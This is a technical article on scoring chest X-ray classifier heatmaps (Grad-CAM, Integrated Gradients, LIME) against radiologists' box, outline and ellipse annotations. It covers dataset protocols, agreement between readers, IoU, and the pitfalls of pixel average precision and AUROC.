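# Testing chest X-ray saliency maps against radiologists' annotations: localisation metrics and where they mislead

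## The classifier, the heatmap and the radiologist's mark

A chest X-ray classifier is a neural network that takes in a radiograph and outputs a probability for each finding on a fixed list. A finding is an abnormality visible on the image, such as pleural effusion (fluid around a lung) or cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart). The probabilities don't show where a finding is. To locate it, researchers apply a saliency method, which uses the classifier and the image to compute a heatmap. The heatmap gives each pixel or region a number meant to represent its importance to one output. In a localisation test, researchers measure how well the high-valued part of the heatmap matches a radiologist's marking of the same finding. Much of the argument about whether heatmaps belong in radiology relies on the results of these tests.

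### What the classifier puts out

Chest X-ray classifiers have produced heatmaps alongside probabilities since at least *CheXNet* (2017), a 121-layer convolutional network that gave a probability of pneumonia and highlighted the regions that indicated it. Each layer of a convolutional network slides small learned filters over its input and produces a stack of grids, called feature maps, whose values record how strongly each learned pattern appears at each location.

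The basic design is still in use. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, trained a 121-layer DenseNet on radiographs from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). They shrink each radiograph to 320 × 320 pixels, and the convolutional layers turn it into 1,024 feature maps of 10 × 10 cells. The network averages each map to a single number. A linear layer combines the 1,024 numbers into 14 raw scores, one per finding, and a sigmoid function converts each raw score into a probability between 0 and 1. The classifier is "multi-label", meaning that one patient can score high on several findings, such as effusion and cardiomegaly. This is possible because every finding has its own sigmoid, so the probabilities need not add up to 1.

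The training labels came from the written radiology reports. These labels record that a radiograph shows an effusion, but not where, so the network learned any localisation seen in the heatmap without location labels.

Developers usually grade such a classifier by its AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Probabilities above a chosen threshold count as positive. Sensitivity is the share of true cases caught at that threshold, and the false positive rate is the share of unaffected cases wrongly flagged. The curve, described in the clinicians' primer *Four overlooked errors in ROC analysis*, plots sensitivity on the vertical axis against the false positive rate on the horizontal axis, with one point for each possible threshold. The area under it is the chance that a random case with the condition scores higher than a random case without it, as the review *Methods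 of determining optimal cut-point of diagnostic biomarkers* explains. Guessing yields 0.5 and perfect ranking yields 1. The network that Chapagai and colleagues trained averaged 0.847 over its 14 findings.

AUROC depends only on ranking, so it can stay high even when the yes-or-no answers become unreliable. When the same team applied their network to Stanford radiographs with the thresholds they had tuned at NIH, its sensitivity for oedema (here, fluid in the lung tissue) dropped from 0.424 to 0.008, with an AUROC of 0.83.

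AUROC doesn't measure what a classifier bases its ranking on. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) pooled radiographs from two hospital systems, one with pneumonia labels on 34.2% of its images and the other with 1.2%. Sorting the pooled test images by hospital alone gave an AUROC of 0.861, while a network trained and tested only on NIH radiographs had an AUROC of 0.750. A classifier can therefore have a respectable AUROC without using anything in the lungs, which is a large part of why people want heatmaps.

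### Three ways to compute a heatmap

Grad-CAM works from the network's last stack of feature maps. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, begin with the gradient of the raw score $y^c$ for class $c$ (here, a finding) with respect to every cell of every feature map $A^k$. In other words, they ask how much the score would move if that cell's value rose a little. Averaging these gradients over the $Z$ cells of a map gives the map one weight, and the heatmap is the weighted sum of all the maps with negative values set to zero:

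$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad L^c = \max\Big(0,\ \sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big)$$

The heatmap starts at the resolution of the feature maps, which is 14 × 14 cells in the networks that Selvaraju and colleagues mainly describe and 10 × 10 in the chest X-ray network above. Each cell in the 10 × 10 grid covers 32 × 32 pixels, a hundredth of the image. Researchers enlarge the grid to the size of the image by bilinear interpolation, which blends neighbouring cells. The enlarged map looks more precise than it is, because interpolation adds no information. A nodule smaller than one cell will still appear as a soft blob.

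Integrated Gradients goes to the other extreme and gives every pixel its own value. The obvious way to do that would be to take the gradient of the output with respect to each pixel. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, show why this fails, with a function of one variable that climbs from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and stays flat afterwards. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, although the input plainly raised the output. Their remedy is to start from a baseline image $x'$, typically all black, move in a straight line to the real image $x$, and add up the gradients along the way:

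$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + t(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,dt$$

In the toy case this gives 1, as it should. The pixel values always add up to the difference between the output for the image and the output for the baseline, a property called completeness. In practice, computing the integral takes between 20 and 300 passes through the network. The maps tend to be grainy. With a black baseline, the factor $(x_i - x'_i)$ is zero for any black pixel, so the darkest parts of a radiograph, which show air, can receive little or no heat however much they affect the prediction.

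LIME needs no gradients and can treat the classifier as a sealed box. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, cut the image into superpixels, small connected patches of similar pixels. They make many copies of the image with random subsets of the superpixels greyed out, run the classifier on each copy, and fit a linear model that predicts the classifier's output from which superpixels are present. Writing $z'$ for the list of ones and zeros that records which patches survive in copy $z$, the fit minimises

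$$\sum_z \pi(z)\,\big(f(z) - w\cdot z'\big)^2$$

where $f$ is the classifier and $\pi(z)$ gives more weight to copies close to the original. A cap on the number of non-zero weights keeps the explanation short. Each superpixel's weight in $w$ becomes its heat, so the map is a patchwork with sharp edges. Some behaviour is out of reach for this approach. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro": no single patch carries the sepia, and switching patches off cannot reveal it. A chest X-ray classifier that relied on the overall contrast of one hospital's scanner would pose much the same problem.

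The choice of heatmap method affects measurements as well as appearance. Chapagai and colleagues measured how strongly each heatmap's heat was concentrated on the chest. With the same DenseNet and the same radiographs, the values for LIME and Grad-CAM correlated at no more than 0.454.

### From image to score

In a localisation test, researchers run an image through a model, use a saliency method to produce a heatmap, resize and normalise the heatmap, and score it against a reference mask. The reference mask is the set of pixels that counts as the finding, and researchers make it from a radiologist's outline, box or ellipse.

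Qin, Sloan and colleagues (2026), in *LEMON*, give a fairly complete example of how to compare a heatmap with radiologists' marks. Their method extends LIME to classifiers that use clinical text and vital signs along with the radiograph. To make the heatmap, they keep only the image superpixels with positive weight, fill each with its weight, rescale the whole map to run from 0 to 1 and resize it. They turn the radiologists' ellipses into a mask of ones and zeros, then compute several scores from the map and the mask. Someone else could reasonably make a different choice at each step. Dropping the negative weights discards evidence against the finding. Rescaling every map to a maximum of 1 removes the difference between a map with strong evidence behind it and one that is faint all over, so the scores reflect where the heat lies but not how much there was.

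Two quantities recur in nearly everything that follows. The area share is the fraction of the image that the reference mask covers. A pixel picked blindfold lands inside the mask with exactly that probability, which makes area share the natural yardstick for luck. Intersection over union, or IoU, compares two regions, say a mask $G$ and the hot part $M$ of a heatmap:

$$\mathrm{IoU} = \frac{|M \cap G|}{|M \cup G|}$$

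Intersection over union (IoU) is the area two regions share divided by the total area they cover together. It is 0 for regions that don't overlap and 1 for identical ones. Two equal-sized regions that each cover half of the other have an IoU of only one third. Because a heatmap is a grid of numbers with no edge, someone has to decide where its hot region ends to get the $M$ used in the comparison.

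The test produces a single score, and a low one could come from the classifier, the heatmap or the radiologist's mark. In 2017, Sundararajan and colleagues discussed a similar test, which measures the percentage of a map's heat that falls inside a human-drawn box around an object. They objected that context can legitimately contribute to a prediction. In one of their photographs of a butterfly, the heat also fell on the leaf. They could not devise an empirical test that would separate faults in the model from faults in the attribution method, so they turned to axioms instead. Most people who work with chest radiographs have continued to use overlap because it is at least measurable.

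### Plausibility and faithfulness

How to compute the overlap and what it measures are separate questions. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the process by which the model reached its output. The field still uses this distinction. The paper is about language models, but the terms also apply to saliency maps, with plausibility in the narrower sense of agreement with what a human expert would point to.

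A heatmap can accurately show what the classifier relied on and still miss the radiologist's mark entirely. If a classifier flags pneumonia whenever a certain hospital's metal marker appears in the corner of the film, a faithful heatmap will highlight that corner and score zero against the radiologist's mark. A method that highlighted the same area of the lower lungs on every film, regardless of the classifier, would score better.

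Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that a test of faithfulness should not use human judgement or human-provided labels, since both bring in people's ideas about what the model ought to do. A radiologist's mask is such a label, so overlap with it measures plausibility unless there is separate evidence that the model uses the finding itself.

Testing faithfulness directly is harder. Selvaraju and colleagues define it as the ability to accurately explain the function the model has learned. They tested Grad-CAM by covering patches of photographs and recording how much the network's score changed. The rank correlation between those changes and Grad-CAM's heatmap values was 0.254, compared with 0.168 for Guided Backpropagation, an older gradient method. They therefore called Grad-CAM more faithful, though 0.254 is a weak correlation by most standards. The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models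 with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes faithfulness as an open validation problem, because the proxies for it rest on different assumptions and can give different results.

### Why people run the test

The most compelling use of saliency maps is catching shortcuts, which are features that correlate with a disease in the training data for reasons unrelated to it. Zech and colleagues trained a network to tell which hospital system a radiograph came from, and its activation maps highlighted the metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, found that heatmaps for COVID-19 classifiers highlighted the left/right markers and image edges. Swapping the markers between positive and negative images changed the classifiers' output more than swapping random patches of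 the same size. The swap makes their case convincing, and they used the heatmaps to choose what to swap. Scoring a heatmap's overlap with a mask is an attempt to do the first step, finding suspicious regions, without a person inspecting every map.

Vendors and researchers also use heatmaps to reassure clinicians. They show one beside each prediction, assuming that a reader will notice when the model "looks in the wrong place", as Chapagai and colleagues put it. A good average overlap then seems to justify trusting the heatmaps. The gap between plausible and faithful explanations is most harmful in this use. Jacovi and Goldberg, considering a judge who relies on a prediction of reoffending, suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case.

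Localisation tests are also used to compare saliency methods. Selvaraju and colleagues reported a localisation error of 56.5% for Grad-CAM on everyday photographs, against 61.1% for an earlier gradient method on the same network. This is the cleanest use of the test, because neither the network nor the images can explain the difference. The method whose maps look most like human marks still scores best, and a developer who wants faithful maps has to show separately that matching human marks makes a map faithful.

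### A small example to score

The same heatmap can seem much better or worse depending on the metric, which is easiest to see by applying all the metrics in use to one made-up case. The image has 400 cells (20 by 20), and the finding covers 16 of them, or 4% of the area. The heatmap has three warm regions on a cold background.

| Region | Cells | Heat per cell | Cells inside the finding | Cells outside the finding |
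|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 3 | 4 | 0 |
| B | 36 | 2 | 8 | 28 |
| C | 60 | 1 | 4 | 56 |
| Background | 300 | 0 | 0 | 300 |
| Whole image | 400 | | 16 | 384 |

The hottest cells all lie inside the finding. The surrounding heat extends well past the finding's edge, much as it does in an enlarged Grad-CAM map, so the heat covers every cell of the finding and 84 cells outside it. All cells within a region are equally hot, so no metric can rank one above another. For metrics that work on superpixels, A, B and C each count as one superpixel, weighted by its heat per cell.

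## How radiologists' marks are made and how far readers agree

The instructions given to radiologists differ considerably between datasets, and they affect both the size of a reference mask and how likely a second radiologist is to draw the same one.

Three of the six reference sets in common use are based on NIH radiographs. The first, *ChestX-ray8* (Wang, Peng and colleagues, 2017), has boxes for eight findings, which carried over into the larger ChestX-ray14 collection. The second has boxes around possible pneumonia, drawn for a competition of the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) (Shih, Wu and colleagues, 2019, *Augmenting the National Institutes of Health Chest Radiograph Dataset with Expert Annotations*). The third has outlines of pneumothorax, which is air between the lung and the chest wall, made for a later competition, SIIM-ACR. *Chest L-Transformer*, a paper on a segmentation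 network, describes how radiologists drew them. CheXlocalize adds outlines to CheXpert, Stanford's collection of radiographs. *VinDr-CXR* (Nguyen, Lam and colleagues, 2020) has boxes on images from two Hanoi hospitals. *REFLACX, a dataset of reports and eye-tracking data for localization of abnormalities* (Bigolin Lanfredi, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) has ellipses that radiologists drew on images from MIMIC-CXR, another large public collection.

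| Set | Findings and images | Shape | Who marked | How they settled disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChestX-ray14 | 8 findings, 983 images | Box | One radiologist per mark | No second reader |
| RSNA | Possible pneumonia, 30,000 images | Box | Three readers for 4,527 images, usually one for the rest | Vote on the category, overlap of the boxes, adjudicator for lone boxes |
| SIIM-ACR | Pneumothorax, 12,047 images | Outline | Six radiologists shared the work | Review by 12 thoracic radiologists, then one adjudicator |
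| CheXlocalize | 10 findings, from a pool of 902 images | Outline | Two radiologists | Earlier panels of three or five had settled which findings were present |
| VinDr-CXR | 22 findings, 18,000 images | Box | Three readers per image | Two senior reviewers for the 3,000 test images, nobody for the rest |
| REFLACX | 14 findings in the main phase, 2,616 images | Ellipse with certainty rating | Five readers for 109 images, one for the rest | Left as drawn |

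### What the readers had to mark

For ChestX-ray14, the radiologist received an image and a keyword such as "pneumonia" and boxed only that finding. The keywords came from software that searched the written reports. When Wang and colleagues tested the software on reports that people had already labelled, 66% of its pneumonia labels and 74% of its infiltration labels were right. The boxes do not record doubt about the keyword, and because only one reader drew each box, there is no way to estimate how repeatable they are. The set is also small. Bigolin Lanfredi and colleagues count 880 images with boxes in ChestX-ray14, fewer than the 983 in the original paper, and Chapagai and colleagues had only 191 boxes in their NIH test set.

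Shih and colleagues gave their 18 readers more careful instructions. Readers had to box any area that was more opaque than its surroundings and could be pneumonia in a patient with cough and fever, using the smallest box that enclosed the whole opacity. They first practised on 50 shared images, where some began by drawing one box around both lungs. On one practice image reproduced in the paper, two readers saw nothing suspicious where their colleagues drew boxes.

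When three people read an RSNA image, any box that didn't overlap another reader's went to an adjudicator, who either kept it as a minority opinion or deleted it. Adjudicators reviewed 30% of the triple-read images, because a box stood alone or because the readers had no majority on the category. When boxes overlapped enough, the team kept only the overlapping area.

More people handled the SIIM-ACR outlines than any of the others. The annotation team also tried having AI models draft outlines for radiologists to review, which sped up the work but produced more false alarms. An outline first drafted by one network could plausibly match another network's heatmap slightly too closely, though nobody seems to have measured this.

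Nguyen and colleagues don't report how well the VinDr-CXR readers agreed, but they released all three readers' boxes for the 15,000 training images, so anyone can calculate it. Their summary counts are some evidence of disagreement. By majority vote, 1.0% of the training images showed interstitial lung disease (scarring or inflammation of the lung's supporting tissue), compared with 7.4% of the test images, for which two senior radiologists reviewed the first three readers' marks and discussed disagreements. For atelectasis, the collapse of part of a lung, the figures were 0.4% and 2.9%. The two groups of images may have differed somewhat, but the share with no finding was similar (70.7% and 68.4%). More likely, the majority vote discarded findings that only one reader marked, while the senior radiologists kept some such findings in the test set.

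Unlike most of the other protocols, CheXlocalize separates deciding whether a finding is present from marking where it is. Panels had already decided which findings each radiograph showed, and two radiologists then outlined every one of them, including each separate patch when there were several.

Of the six sets, only REFLACX has a graded certainty for each mark in its final form. Readers rated each ellipse on a five-step scale from "Unlikely" (under 10%) through "Possibly" (50%) to "Consistent with" (over 90%). They could attach several labels to one ellipse when the same shadow might be, say, atelectasis or consolidation (air spaces filled with fluid or other material). The same ellipse can therefore appear in the reference masks for two findings, although at most one of them may be right.

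### What the shape does to a score

A box is quick to draw and includes a lot of healthy tissue. Take a finding that is a perfect ellipse, with half-axes $a$ and $b$, and a heatmap whose hot region matches it exactly. If the reference is the upright box around the finding, the hot region lies entirely inside the box, and

$$\mathrm{IoU} = \frac{\pi ab}{4ab} = \frac{\pi}{4} \approx 0.79$$

So a flawless map loses a fifth of the available score to the corners. Tilting makes it worse. For an ellipse $r$ times as long as it is wide, lying at 45 degrees, the IoU with its box is

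$$\mathrm{IoU} = \frac{\pi r}{2(1 + r^2)}$$

which is 0.47 for $r = 3$ and 0.30 for $r = 5$. Many pneumothoraces are thin crescents that follow the curve of the chest wall, and they fill even less of their boxes. A researcher who compares a method's IoU on pneumothorax boxes with its IoU on pneumothorax outlines is partly comparing geometry.

The box around an upright ellipse has 27% more area than the ellipse, so a randomly chosen pixel is 27% more likely to fall in the box. Using the box therefore makes it easier to score a hit but harder to get a high IoU.

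Combining readers' marks also changes the size of the mask. Suppose two readers draw equal boxes that each cover half of the other. The intersection is half the size of one box, and the union is one and a half times its size. A heatmap that matches the first reader's box exactly has an IoU of 0.50 with the intersection and 0.67 with the union. The RSNA set shows this effect because the team intersected boxes only where several people had read the image. Test boxes average 51,063 pixels and training boxes 77,663, or about 4.9% and 7.4% of a 1,024 × 1,024 image. A region of average training size that completely enclosed an average test box would have an IoU of only 0.66. Shih and colleagues list this shrinkage among their limitations and mention a weighted average of the coordinates as an alternative.

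A single reader may also draw several marks for one finding, for instance an effusion on each side. Chapagai and colleagues merged 1,660 boxes from the VinDr-CXR test set into 1,243 masks, one for each pairing of a radiograph with a finding. Merging is sensible, since the classifier gives one probability for "effusion" rather than one per lung, but it changes the scores. If a heatmap exactly covers the left of two equal boxes and ignores the right, its peak hits one of two targets when the boxes are scored separately, but the only target when they are merged. Mean IoU is 0.5 either way. If the heatmap exactly covers both boxes, the merged IoU rises to 1, but the box-by-box average stays at 0.5 because the heat on one box counts as error when the other is scored.

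Some researchers instead discard marks. Ghelichkhan and Tasdizen (2025) wanted one box for each statement in a REFLACX report for *A Comparison of Object Detection and Phrase Grounding Models*. They turned the ellipses into boxes and, where a statement matched several, picked one at random from those with the highest certainty. If a statement describes haze in both lungs and the chosen box covers only one, a model that marks the other lung scores zero for a correct answer.

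A certainty cut-off has a similar effect. Suppose a reader is over 90% sure of an opacity in the right lung and 50% sure of an equally large one in the left. A heatmap that exactly covers both has an IoU of 1 if marks rated "Possibly" count, and 0.5 if only marks with the top rating count. A strict cut-off probably raises scores on average, because the remaining marks tend to be conspicuous. It also turns some uncertain cases into negatives. In the adjudicated RSNA data, an image whose only box was "low probability" was labelled as having no pneumonia-like opacity.

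### How far readers agree

The CheXlocalize team measured reader agreement with a "human benchmark". Three more radiologists, certified in Vietnam and with 9 to 18 years of experience, outlined the test images under the same instructions as the two who had drawn the reference. The team scored their outlines against the reference in the same way as the heatmaps. Although the three radiologists, like the first two, already knew which findings were present, their highest mean IoU across the ten findings was 0.720, for cardiomegaly.

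The same three radiologists also marked the most representative point of each finding. Chapagai and colleagues calculate that, across 520 findings, this point fell inside the reference outline 88.8% of the time. Radiologists evidently agree much better about a finding's location than about its boundaries.

In REFLACX, the same five radiologists all read 59 images in a first round, discussed their worst disagreements, received written instructions, and then read 50 new images in a second round. Bigolin Lanfredi and colleagues computed the IoU between every pair of readers who both rated a finding "Possibly" or higher. They also computed Fleiss' kappa for whether the finding was present, a measure on which 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. The last column below comes from Ghelichkhan and Tasdizen, who trained a model to draw a box given a radiograph and a statement from its report. They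 tested it on images that the same five radiologists had marked.

| Finding | IoU between readers, rounds 1 and 2 | Kappa for presence, rounds 1 and 2 | Trained model's IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarged heart | 0.75, 0.75 | 0.56, 0.55 | 0.77 |
| Consolidation | 0.36, 0.37 | 0.36, 0.50 | 0.31 |
| Atelectasis | 0.29, 0.37 | 0.34, 0.25 | 0.32 |
| Pleural effusion (round 1), any pleural abnormality (round 2 and model) | 0.37, 0.27 | 0.53, 0.67 | 0.29 |
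| Pulmonary oedema | 0.25, 0.36 | 0.22, 0.10 | 0.28 |

These IoUs come from small samples of 11 to 33 images each, and rarer findings have even fewer. The pneumothorax figures (0.41 and 0.27) are based on three images per round. The IoU column also overstates how far readers agree, because an image is left out of the calculation if one reader saw oedema and the other four didn't. The kappa for oedema suggests that this happened often.

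Prakash, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *CheXTemporal*, found much the same with different readers, who drew boxes. Their dataset pairs each patient's current radiograph with an earlier one, and a second radiologist re-marked a sample without seeing the first set of boxes. Over 497 cases, the mean IoU was about 0.43 after matching each box to its best counterpart. About 70% of matched boxes reached an IoU of 0.3, and 39% reached 0.5, a common threshold for object detectors. Cardiomegaly again had the highest mean IoU, at about 0.70. Consolidation on the earlier images and pneumothorax on the current ones had the lowest, both near 0.31. The team gave up boxing oedema because they judged it too diffuse.

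Readers' boxes overlap well for the heart partly because it is large. Suppose one reader draws a square box and another draws one that extends 20 pixels further on every side. For a heart 400 pixels across, the IoU is $(400/440)^2 = 0.83$. For a nodule 60 pixels across, it is $(60/100)^2 = 0.36$, although the two readers differ by the same distance.

Agreement depends on a visible edge as well as on size. Oedema often spreads over much of both lungs, yet readers' marks for it still overlap poorly. When the REFLACX readers drew a box around the heart and lungs together, their IoU was 0.92 in both rounds. It fell to around 0.3 when the same readers marked findings that faded gradually into normal lung.

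### What a low human score does to a heatmap's score

How good an IoU of 0.35 is depends on the finding. For consolidation, two REFLACX radiologists agree with each other at about that level, so a heatmap scoring 0.35 matches the reference about as well as another radiologist's drawing would. For an enlarged heart, 0.35 is less than half the agreement between radiologists, which indicates a problem. An average over ten findings combines both cases, and it can rise or fall with the mix of findings even when the heatmaps stay the same.

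The trained model scores close to the readers on every row of the table above, but this does not establish the human score as a ceiling. Some of the closeness may be coincidence, because the model used boxes instead of ellipses, was given different images, and had access to the report's wording.

The human score is not a strict limit on what a method can score. Suppose two readers draw equal boxes ten units wide, one shifted four units sideways. The boxes share six units out of fourteen, an IoU of 0.43, which is the same as the CheXTemporal average. A box halfway between them shares eight units out of twelve with each, an IoU of 0.67. A method that draws the typical mark can therefore score higher than every individual reader, even if it uses no information the readers lack.

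*A 178-clinical-center experiment of integrating AI solutions for lung pathology diagnosis* reports that an AI system outlined pneumothoraces on difficult SIIM-ACR images more accurately than three radiologists, although the radiologists were better at judging whether one was present. Heatmaps trail CheXlocalize's radiologist benchmark on most findings but beat it on atelectasis and consolidation. The reference outlines for those two findings are probably loose enough that a broad blob in the usual place matches them as well as a careful outline by a radiologist trained in another country. The result is therefore unlikely to mean that heatmaps locate consolidation better than radiologists do.

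Low agreement therefore causes the most trouble when researchers compare two good methods. If readers differ by this much, a gain from 0.35 to 0.40 may mean that a method locates consolidation better, or only that its regions are closer in size to those these radiologists tend to draw. More images would narrow the confidence interval but wouldn't resolve that ambiguity. A second, independent set of marks on the same images would help, but of the datasets above, only CheXlocalize, the VinDr-CXR training images and small parts of RSNA and REFLACX have one.

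### Evidence that lies outside the mark

Even when readers agree completely, they mark the finding, and the evidence for it can be somewhere else. Cardiomegaly is the clearest example. Radiologists divide the greatest width of the heart by the greatest inner width of the chest, and on a standard frontal film of an adult they usually call the heart enlarged if the ratio exceeds one half. They mark only the heart, but a classifier that had learned this rule would also need the inner edges of the ribs. A faithful heatmap would highlight those edges, which would count as error. A heatmap that highlighted only the heart would score better, but it could highlight the same area in patients with normal hearts, since the heart is in roughly the same place on every frontal chest film.

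To identify pneumothorax, radiologists look for the thin line of the lung's edge and a zone beyond it without the fine branching vessels that cross normal lung. Their outline includes this zone, but it looks empty only in comparison with the lung next to it. Integrated Gradients with a black baseline tends to miss dark areas, including trapped air. Because much of the evidence is the absence of vessels, LIME may have to add something to the zone to remove that evidence. A saliency map can therefore score low even when the classifier reads pneumothorax correctly.

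Doctors diagnose pneumonia from symptoms and laboratory tests as well as the radiograph, so part of the evidence isn't in the image. Dataset builders have handled this in different ways. Wang and colleagues had pneumonia boxed like any other finding. Shih and colleagues told readers to imagine that the patient had a cough and fever. Nguyen and colleagues made pneumonia a label for the whole image, with no box, and the CheXlocalize team left it out because it is a clinical diagnosis. Two papers that report localisation of "pneumonia" may therefore be testing against quite different annotations.

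REFLACX also records where radiologists looked, using an eye tracker that followed their gaze as they dictated. Bigolin Lanfredi and colleagues turned each reader's gaze into a heatmap, weighted by how long the eyes rested on each spot, and correlated it with that reader's own ellipses. The average correlation was 0.380, only modestly higher than the 0.326 for a baseline map with no information about the particular patient's disease. The baseline was one average gaze map, made from all the readings and fitted to the position of each patient's chest. Part of the reason the difference was so small is that a full reading includes checking areas that turn out to be normal. When Ghelichkhan and Tasdizen kept only the gaze from shortly before and during each sentence of the report and drew a box around it, the boxes contained 75% of the area that radiologists had marked as abnormal.

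## Ranking pixels: average precision and ROC area

Ranking metrics use every possible cut-off, so researchers don't have to choose where a heatmap's hot region ends. They treat each pixel as a case to classify. The pixel's heat is its score, and its label is positive if it lies inside the mask of the finding and negative if it lies outside. Researchers can then compute the same kinds of area under a curve that they use to evaluate classifiers, with pixels in place of patients.

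### From heat to a score

Imagine a threshold $t$ that starts at the hottest value in the map and moves down. Let $M_t$ be the pixels with heat of at least $t$, and $G$ the reference mask. Precision is the share of the selected pixels that lie inside the mask, and recall is the share of the mask selected so far:

$$P(t) = \frac{|M_t \cap G|}{|M_t|}, \qquad R(t) = \frac{|M_t \cap G|}{|G|}$$

Pixel average precision adds up the gains in recall, each multiplied by the precision at that point:

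$$\mathrm{AP} = \sum_n (R_n - R_{n-1})\,P_n$$

Here $n$ indexes the distinct heat values from hottest to coldest. The sum estimates the area under the precision-recall curve, so many papers call it AUPRC. In the 400-cell example, cells with equal heat enter together, so there are only four steps.

| Heat of selected cells | Cells selected | Inside the finding | Recall | Precision | Added to the score |
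|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | 4 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.25 × 1.00 = 0.25 |
| 2 or more | 40 | 12 | 0.75 | 0.30 | 0.50 × 0.30 = 0.15 |
| 1 or more | 100 | 16 | 1.00 | 0.16 | 0.25 × 0.16 = 0.04 |
| Any | 400 | 16 | 1.00 | 0.04 | 0 |

The average precision is 0.44.

Pixel AUROC is the chance that a random pixel inside the mask is hotter than a random pixel outside it, with a tie counting as half a win:

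$$\mathrm{AUROC} = \frac{1}{|G|\,|\bar G|}\sum_{i \in G}\sum_{j \notin G}\Big(\mathbb{1}[h_i > h_j] + \tfrac12\,\mathbb{1}[h_i = h_j]\Big)$$

where $h_i$ is the heat of pixel $i$ and $\bar G$ is everything outside the mask. The four finding cells in region A beat all 384 outside cells. The eight in region B beat 356 and tie with 28, for 370 wins each. The four in region C beat 300 and tie with 56, for 328 each. That makes 5,808 wins out of 6,144 pairs, an AUROC of about 0.95.

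The same map scores 0.44 on average precision and 0.95 on AUROC. Most of the gap comes from the 300 cold background cells, because more than three quarters of the pairs in the AUROC compare a finding cell with one of them, and the finding cell always ranks higher. Cropping the image to the 100 warm cells would lower the AUROC to 0.75 but leave average precision at 0.44, because every finding cell ranks above the cold background. On a radiograph, the equivalent easy pixels are the shoulders, the neck and the air beside the patient.

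AUROC also changes little when the mistakes are at the top of the ranking. Suppose the four hottest cells were on a metal marker in the corner instead of on the finding, and the four finding cells they had covered were now in region B. Average precision would fall from 0.44 to 0.27, but AUROC only from 0.95 to 0.93. Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015), in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, give a general warning that ROC plots can mislead when negatives far outnumber positives. Chest films usually have this imbalance, since most pixels lie outside the finding.

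### The chance level moves with the size of the finding

A blank map gives every pixel the same heat value, so all the pixels pass the threshold together. Recall jumps from 0 to 1, and precision equals the fraction of the image that the mask covers. The map's average precision is therefore that fraction, and a random ranking of many pixels gives the same figure on average. This chance level is 0.04 in the example, 0.005 for a nodule covering 0.5% of the film, and 0.15 for a heart covering 15%. The chance level for AUROC is 0.5 regardless of the size of the finding.

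The dependence goes beyond the floor. Take a hot region that contains 80% of the finding and 10% of everything else. With area share $\pi$, its precision is

$$P = \frac{0.8\,\pi}{0.8\,\pi + 0.1\,(1-\pi)}$$

which is 0.04 for the nodule, 0.25 for a finding covering 4% of the image and 0.59 for the heart. The map separates finding from background equally well in all three cases, and a table of precisions would suggest that it locates hearts well and nodules hardly at all.

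Averaging over findings makes this worse. Suppose method A scores 0.10 on the nodule and 0.45 on the heart, and method B scores 0.02 and 0.55. B has the higher mean, 0.285 to 0.275, although its nodule score is only 4 times the chance level and A's is 20 times. Large findings dominate the average because their scores can differ more in absolute terms.

Boyd, Santos Costa and colleagues (2012), in *Unachievable Region in Precision-Recall Space and Its Effect on Empirical Evaluation*, showed that even the worst possible ranking gets part of the area for free:

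$$\mathrm{AUPRC}_{\min} = 1 + \frac{(1-\pi)\ln(1-\pi)}{\pi}$$

The minimum is about 0.02 for an area share of 4% and 0.31 for one of 50%. Boyd and colleagues recommend subtracting the minimum and dividing by the remaining range, so that scores on every task run from 0 to 1. After this correction, a random map would still score about 0.003 on the nodule and 0.08 on the heart, and they acknowledge that it reduces the effect of skew without eliminating it.

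They considered subtracting the chance level instead, but decided against it partly because a poor ranking would then get a negative score. For heatmaps, a negative score seems useful because it would show at once that the heat avoids the finding. Either way, readers need a separate score for each finding, alongside the finding's area share.

### Ties, and what a ranking leaves out

Superpixel methods such as LIME give every pixel in a patch the same heat, and these ties cap the average precision. If the best patch has 40 cells and contains the whole 16-cell finding, a map that picks exactly that patch scores 0.40. Ties also limit a Grad-CAM map if every pixel in a cell takes the cell's value. A nodule of 16 × 16 pixels inside one 32 × 32 cell can then score at most 0.25. Enlarging the map by bilinear interpolation breaks these ties but adds no finer evidence of where the finding is.

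Methods that set negative values to zero create another large group of ties. Suppose the 100 warm cells in the example missed the finding completely. All 16 finding cells would then be among the 300 cold ones, entering at the last step with a precision of 0.04. A map that highlights only the wrong place therefore gets the same average precision as a blank one. AUROC does separate them here, giving 0.37 for the misplaced map and 0.50 for the blank one.

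Software tools handle ties differently, which can change the score considerably. Chen, Miao and colleagues compared ten tools in *Commonly used software tools produce conflicting and overly-optimistic AUPRC values* (2024). Some use the step rule given above. Some join the points of the precision-recall curve with straight lines, which tends to inflate the area. Others fill in the points expected if the tied items were in random order. For the 400-cell map, the step rule gives 0.44, the random-order rule 0.51 and straight lines 0.63.

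One of the tools ranks tied items by their order in the input file. Depending on that order, average precision for the example could be anywhere from 0.40 to 0.84. Image files usually store pixels from the top row to the bottom, so a finding near the top of the lungs would score higher just because of its position.

Chen and colleagues found the same problem in real data. When they scored a classifier that gave only yes-or-no answers, the extreme case of ties, the ten tools returned six different values between 0.416 and 0.684, though most agreed on AUROC. A comparison of LIME with a method that gives every pixel its own value could therefore depend partly on the software, so a paper that reports average precision should state the rule it used.

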